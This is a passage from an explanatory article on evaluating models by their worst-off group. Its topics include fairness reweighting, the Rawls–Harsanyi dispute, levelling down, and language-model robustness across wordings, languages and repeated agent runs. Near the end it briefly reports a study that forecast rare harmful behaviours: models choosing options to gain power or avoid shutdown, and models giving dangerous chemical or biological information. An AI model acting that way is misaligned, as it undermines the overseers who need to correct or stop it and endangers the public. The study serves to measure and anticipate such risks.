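| Difference between the groups | Hold equal |
|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, such as more severe cases | The inputs |
| How common a disease is, when the disease causes the symptoms that the model uses | The true outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
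| How the inputs relate to the outcome | The predicted risk, if the model is ideal for each group |

The second row effectively compares sick patients across groups, and healthy patients separately. The third row tests whether people with the same predicted risk have the outcome equally often in each group.

The researchers recommend using these comparisons alongside ordinary group scores, and using knowledge of the causes to decide what to hold equal. When the causes are unknown, the comparisons can still test a hypothesis about them. On census data from California, the recorded inputs explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the task was predicting income than when it was predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but made little difference to the income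 predictions. This suggests that the relation between inputs and outcome differs more between groups for insurance than for income.

A gap that disappears after reweighting does not prove that the model is good. If the surgery model reversed all its predictions, it would be wrong on 60% of severe cases and 95% of mild ones in both age groups, and differences in severity would again explain the whole gap. Measuring its regret would reveal the problem. A similar problem arises when the inputs almost reveal who belongs to the group, as some medical images do. The reweighted population then consists almost entirely of the group's own members, so its score will be close to the group's whatever the cause of the gap. And if the data misrepresent the people on whom the model will be used, both ordinary and reweighted scores can mislead.

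### Whether the worst-off group should decide

Even when a low score reflects real harm, an evaluator needs a reason to choose between models by their scores on the worst-off group. The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst off comes from the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Under this principle, a society should choose the economic system that makes its least advantaged class better off than any other feasible system would, while protecting equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

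The principle concerns income, wealth and positions of power, so applying it to error rates is only an analogy. The analogy seems closest where a model's mistakes affect access to those things, as in lending or hiring. Even there, the group with the lowest accuracy may not be the least advantaged group in society.

Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing what place in society they will have, and argues that they would protect themselves against the worst place. The economist John Harsanyi started from a similar situation but argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone should choose whatever gives the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over everyone. If all mistakes by a predictive model are equally harmful, this means choosing the model with the lowest average error.

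Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* that maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible, leads to absurd decisions and would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone with good fortune, including people in reasonably good health. Models Q and R from the discussion of group scores show why this objection is strong, since maximin ranks R above Q even though R makes far more mistakes overall.

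Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, attributes the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than to a technical error by either side. Rawls's choice without probabilities represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's equal probabilities represent impersonality. If that is right, measuring a model cannot show which criterion to use.

Other positions fall between the two. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. An evaluator can do this by averaging the group risks with larger weights on the worst groups. Under such a rule, a small gain for the worst group would not always outweigh a large loss elsewhere. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach an adequate level and tolerate inequality above it.

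### Equal scores and levelling down

Much of the criticism of group-wise evaluation concerns the goal of equal scores. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that methods for equalising scores often "level down", making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it finds 60% of future cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients. A developer raises the figure for Black patients to 70% by flagging more of the uncertain cases, which also causes more false alarms. If any further increase would cause too many false alarms, the developer can still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients, until the system finds only 70% of their cancers too. The system would then miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and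 no Black patient would benefit.

This happens because requiring equal scores does not set the level at which they must be equal. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the predictions that the model is least sure about reduces accuracy only slightly, so the way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is to change uncertain predictions in both groups, raising one score and lowering the other.

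Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that in both, gains for the worse-off group came with losses for the better-off group. They acknowledge that these results alone do not show whether the losses were necessary. Stronger evidence comes from a 2022 study by Dominik Zietlow and others, which Mittelstadt and colleagues cite as finding that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the average share of positive cases detected in every group.

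Maximising the worst score does not require equality, so this objection largely doesn't apply to it. In the cancer example, the worst score is 70% with or without the second step, so a developer who cares only about that score has no reason to take the step or avoid it. Breaking ties by average performance would give the developer a reason to avoid it. Harsanyi's objection still applies, because under maximin even a tiny gain in the worst group justifies a large loss in another.

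Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a stated level on a measure such as the share of cancers found. Lowering one group's score never helps meet this requirement. They tested this on census data by using a separate decision threshold for each group and gradually raising the minimum share of each group that had to receive a positive prediction. The disadvantaged group's share rose until it matched the advantaged group's, and then both rose together.

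This avoids levelling down on the chosen measure, but it doesn't make the model better at telling cases apart. More than 75% of the people in the data had a negative label, so accuracy fell sharply as the required share approached 100%. Someone still has to decide how high a minimum is worth the extra false positives.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Whether a model meets a minimum standard depends on its risk in each group, not its regret, because a wrong diagnosis is no better for the patient when no other model would have done better. If the standard allows an error of at most 20%, the model in the opening example fails in group A and passes in group B. Retraining may not fix the failure, however. With a lowest achievable error of 30% in group A, the developer would have to obtain more informative inputs or leave the decisions in that group to people. It would be worth checking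 the labels before doing either.

Regret, the rate of avoidable mistakes, is a better guide to repairable defects than the error rate. Suppose a model makes 620 mistakes on 2,000 cases from group A, 20 of them avoidable, and 1,200 mistakes on 8,000 cases from group B, 1,040 of them avoidable. Group A has the higher error rate (31% against 15%), but group B has the higher regret (13% against 1%). The number of cases also matters, because a rare group with very high regret may have fewer avoidable mistakes than a common group with moderate regret. A developer may still fix the rare group first, for instance because its mistakes are more harmful.

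To forecast total harm, a hospital can multiply the expected number of mistakes in each group by the harm per mistake, then add the results. If a mistake in group A is ten times as harmful as one in group B, the model causes 6,200 units of harm in A and 1,200 in B. The hospital should expect most of the harm in group A, even though the best available repair would prevent more harm in group B (1,040 units) than in group A (200 units).

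Even if the hospital doesn't know the future mix of patients, it can calculate the average harm per case for each group, which is 3.1 units in A and 0.15 in B. As with error rates, the average harm for any mix of the two groups lies between these figures.

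## Language models tested across wordings, languages and repeated runs

The groups discussed so far consist of different cases, such as patients, photographs or comments. A language model can also give different results on the same case when the user rewords the request, translates it or simply runs it again. An evaluator can take the worst result across wordings, languages, runs or types of task.

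Evaluators can compare scores across languages and task types much as they do across named groups. CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, has ordinary tasks, tasks that test for hallucination (making things up) and tasks with ambiguous requests. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 80%, 48% and 46% of these tasks, respectively, an average of 58%. GPT-5 succeeded on 66%, 60% and 36%, an average of 54%. Claude scored higher on average and on ambiguous requests, the worst type for both models, but 12 points lower on hallucination.

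When evaluators test a model on several wordings of each request, or run each request several times, they usually take the lowest result for each request and average these over all requests. The worst wording can differ between requests, so the score does not describe performance on any single style of writing.

### The worst of eleven wordings

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took varied user requests and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each. They checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand so every version was fluent and had the same meaning. Seven models answered all eleven wordings of each request. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the probability that the model's answer was better, so a score of 50% means the two were equally good.

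| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.5% | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% |

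Larger Llama models had higher average scores, but their scores did not vary less between wordings. The standard deviation was 13.3 points for the smallest model and 15.6 for the largest. Almost no wording was the worst for all seven models, so a developer could not fix this by telling users which wordings to avoid.

Much of the 45-point range for the largest Llama model comes from taking the extremes of eleven results. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, the best and worst of eleven would be about 50 points apart on average. Some of the spread may come from randomness in the answers or the judging. Running a single wording eleven times would show how large the range is without any rewording.

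### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer studies mostly measure the average loss from rewording, not the worst result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that could take actions through software tools. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The researchers divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and capped the ratio at 1.

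On 26 airline customer service tasks, the ratio was 0.87 for GPT-5.2 and 1.00 for GPT-5.5, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that involve searching the web, several models did markedly worse when the questions were paraphrased. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service tasks allow few valid courses of action, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different search.

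Across both benchmarks, more accurate agents were not clearly less sensitive to wording. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the four most accurate agents kept 84% to 90% of their accuracy when tasks were paraphrased, compared with 79% to 91% for the four least accurate.

Paraphrases written by a model may also understate models' sensitivity to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that such paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language, and found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that training models to follow instructions raises their average performance but leaves most of this sensitivity in place.

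A model can have a small average loss from rewording and still have a poor worst-wording score. Suppose each request has eleven wordings and a model answers 95% of all wordings correctly. The share of requests it answers correctly in every wording could be anywhere from 45%, if no request has more than one mistake, to 95%, if the mistakes all fall on the same 5% of requests. At an average of 99%, the range is 89% to 99%, so the gap between the average and worst-wording scores must eventually narrow as models approach perfect scores. The average loss from rewording has probably fallen on structured tasks, but these studies do not establish how much the worst-wording score has improved.

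### Gaps between languages

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through sequences of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged a judge score of 89.1 over eight sequences but scored 72.6 on the worst. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B averaged 79.0 on sequences of languages with plenty of training text, but scored 18.8 on its worse sequence of low-resource languages, which have little. Only two of the eight sequences were low-resource, so the overall average depends heavily on which languages the tester included.

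Gaps between languages also appear when agents carry out tasks. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) machine-translated a benchmark of tasks with simulated phone apps, such as email and calendars, into ten languages. They tested seven agents and counted a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages. Across the seven agents, the gap ranged from 8.8 to 18.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap but the lowest scores of the three leading commercial agents.

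Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to agent failures, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to grading errors. If the same proportions held for Claude, agent failures would account for about five of its nine points. Some failures came from differences in grammar. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often do not mark plurals or use articles, so an instruction that clearly refers to one email in English may seem to cover several when translated, and the agent may change more than the user wanted.

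The gap between languages also depends on task difficulty. On simple versions of the algorithmic puzzles in *XLGoBench* (2026), accuracy was near 100% in every language. Gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity and were largest for Tamil and Telugu. An evaluator who tests only easy tasks could therefore conclude that a model works equally well in all languages.

When scores are close to 100, a small gap can mean a large relative difference in error rates. On mathematical reasoning in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages. If these scores are accuracies, its error rate was 4.5 times as high in the low-resource languages. Open-weight models' scores dropped much more from English to low-resource languages. A score for a whole language can also hide failures on one of its dialects.

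### Success on every run

An airline that lets an agent change bookings needs it to handle a request correctly every time. To measure this, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a score called pass^k in *τ-bench*. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent's success rate on a task is θ, that task contributes θ^k to the average. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

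These three agents each have an average success rate of 90%:

| Success rates on the tasks | All 8 runs succeed | At least one of 8 succeeds | Success rate on the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | 100% | 90% |
| 100% on half, 80% on the rest | 58% | 100% | 80% |
| 100% on nine tenths, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 0% |

For a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks have the same success rate, and highest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. It therefore ranks these two kinds of agent in the opposite order from worst-task accuracy. Concentrated failures can be easier to manage, because a developer can find the failing tasks and give them to people. Until then, a customer with one of those requests won't benefit from trying again.

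All three agents fail 100 of every 1,000 runs when the runs are spread evenly over the tasks. They differ in how reliably their successes repeat, which pass^k measures.

To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

(c choose k) / (n choose k)

This estimate is unbiased. With 16 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, it is 10%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 17% for the same results. This second estimate is too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its kth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

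In the original experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail customer service tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues call this quite inconsistent. But if its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed a substantial share of tasks very reliably.

### Agents in 2026

Three recent benchmarks allow the same comparison for newer agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested agents three times on aircraft emergency procedures, and CAR-bench also uses three runs. The last column below shows what the all-run score would be if the agent had the same success rate on every task.

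| Agent and benchmark | Average | All runs succeed | With equal success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, *cua-speedrun* (5 runs) | 87% | 84% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CAR-bench (3 runs) | 67% | 58% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, CAR-bench (3 runs) | 68% | 53% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, *AeroCopilotBench* (3 runs) | 59% | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, *AeroCopilotBench* (3 runs) | 59% | 43% | 21% |

In every row, failures are much more concentrated than they would be if success rates were equal. The two cockpit agents have nearly identical averages but differ by eight points in repeatability. On CAR-bench, the agent with the slightly higher average has the lower all-run score.

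Other tests show larger differences between agents. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times each on software tasks, some with long chains of dependent steps. The share of tasks solved at least once varied by only seven points between models, but the share solved in all five runs ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The leading models' all-run scores were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average scores. Coding agents did much worse in *SWE Atlas* (2026), where scores for succeeding in all three runs were a half to a third of those for succeeding at least once.

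Success in one run can be weak evidence about the next. In *Unsatz* (2026), which tests scientific discovery in simulated worlds, DeepSeek and Gemini agents succeeded in 70% of later runs after an initial success, compared with 6% after an initial failure.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Their measure covers more than success on repeated runs, including how much an agent's actions and costs vary, how well it predicts its own failures, and how it copes with rewording and technical faults. For repeated runs, they give each task a score of

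(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

This measures consistency, not dependable success. If an agent improves from no successes in five runs to four, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. In Princeton's results, the least accurate agent succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than many far more accurate agents. Pass^k can therefore rise even when progress on this measure is slow. The finding about open-ended tasks is still a reason for caution, because Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors by its combined measure.

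Run-to-run variation also makes it harder to compare agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 combinations of task and agent configuration five times each. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores was noise between runs, so a small lead in one run may well disappear in the next.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

A few repeated runs cannot measure a failure that happens once in a million requests. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, they only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows for up to about 3,000 failures in a million requests.

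In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model's answer to each test request will show an unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability directly when the behaviour is a specific output. This gives more information about each request than recording whether its answers were good, because a request that has produced only good answers may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad one. The researchers then forecast the largest of these probabilities among many more requests.

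Their method works as follows:

1. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarer requests expected in a larger deployment.

On such a line, making the request ten times rarer always multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose p is at least 0.01% for the worst 1 in 100 requests and at least 0.1% for the worst 1 in 1,000. Using base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast value of −log p is then 2.25 for the worst 1 in 10,000 requests, which makes p about 0.6%, and about 1.69 for the worst 1 in 100,000, which makes p about 2.1%.

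In using a straight line, Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of requests above a given score eventually falls exponentially as the score rises. This is one of three patterns that, under fairly general conditions in extreme value theory, the highest values of a random quantity can follow as the sample grows. If the real tail falls more slowly than exponentially, the worst requests will be worse than forecast. The line also uses only ten points, so a few unusual test requests can shift it considerably.

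The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

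They also tested whether system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set a model's role, would lead a model to answer multiple-choice questions with harmful options, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. The error was 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the harmful option more likely than not, which is where a developer would most need a forecast.

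The risk of failure can add up over many requests even when no single request is especially risky. If 10,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The method can also forecast this total risk, but it assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. The forecast can be wrong if users change their behaviour or use the model for something new. The experiments also covered deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test set, far short of the billions of requests that a popular model handles.

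### How prompts differ from groups

A worst-wording score depends on which paraphrases the tester writes, and another tester would probably write a different set with a different worst member. Older patients, by comparison, are present in a hospital whether or not an evaluator lists them as a group. Testers also rarely know how often people use each wording, and failing on a phrasing nobody would use can lower a model's score without affecting any user.

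The lowest score also falls as the tester tries more variants. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others. It will answer every wording correctly for 77% of requests with five wordings each, 57% with eleven, and less than 1% with 100. Adding a wording can lower the minimum but never raise it, even if the tester measures the model's success rate on each wording perfectly, so the drop is not only due to the sampling bias in a minimum over noisy group scores.

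Cao and colleagues found that ten paraphrases were enough for a stable estimate of how much performance varies, but this does not show that ten is the right number for measuring the worst case. Testers can make worst-wording scores more comparable by deciding in advance how many variants to use and how to generate them. Drawing the variants from real users' requests would make the score more relevant, and a low percentile would depend less on the number of variants than the minimum does. Fixing the number of repeated runs also makes scores more comparable, since pass^8 cannot exceed pass^3 for the same agent and tasks.

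Languages are closer to ordinary groups, because their speakers exist independently of the test. But when testers translate a test into another language, a low score can reflect flaws in the translation as well as in the model.
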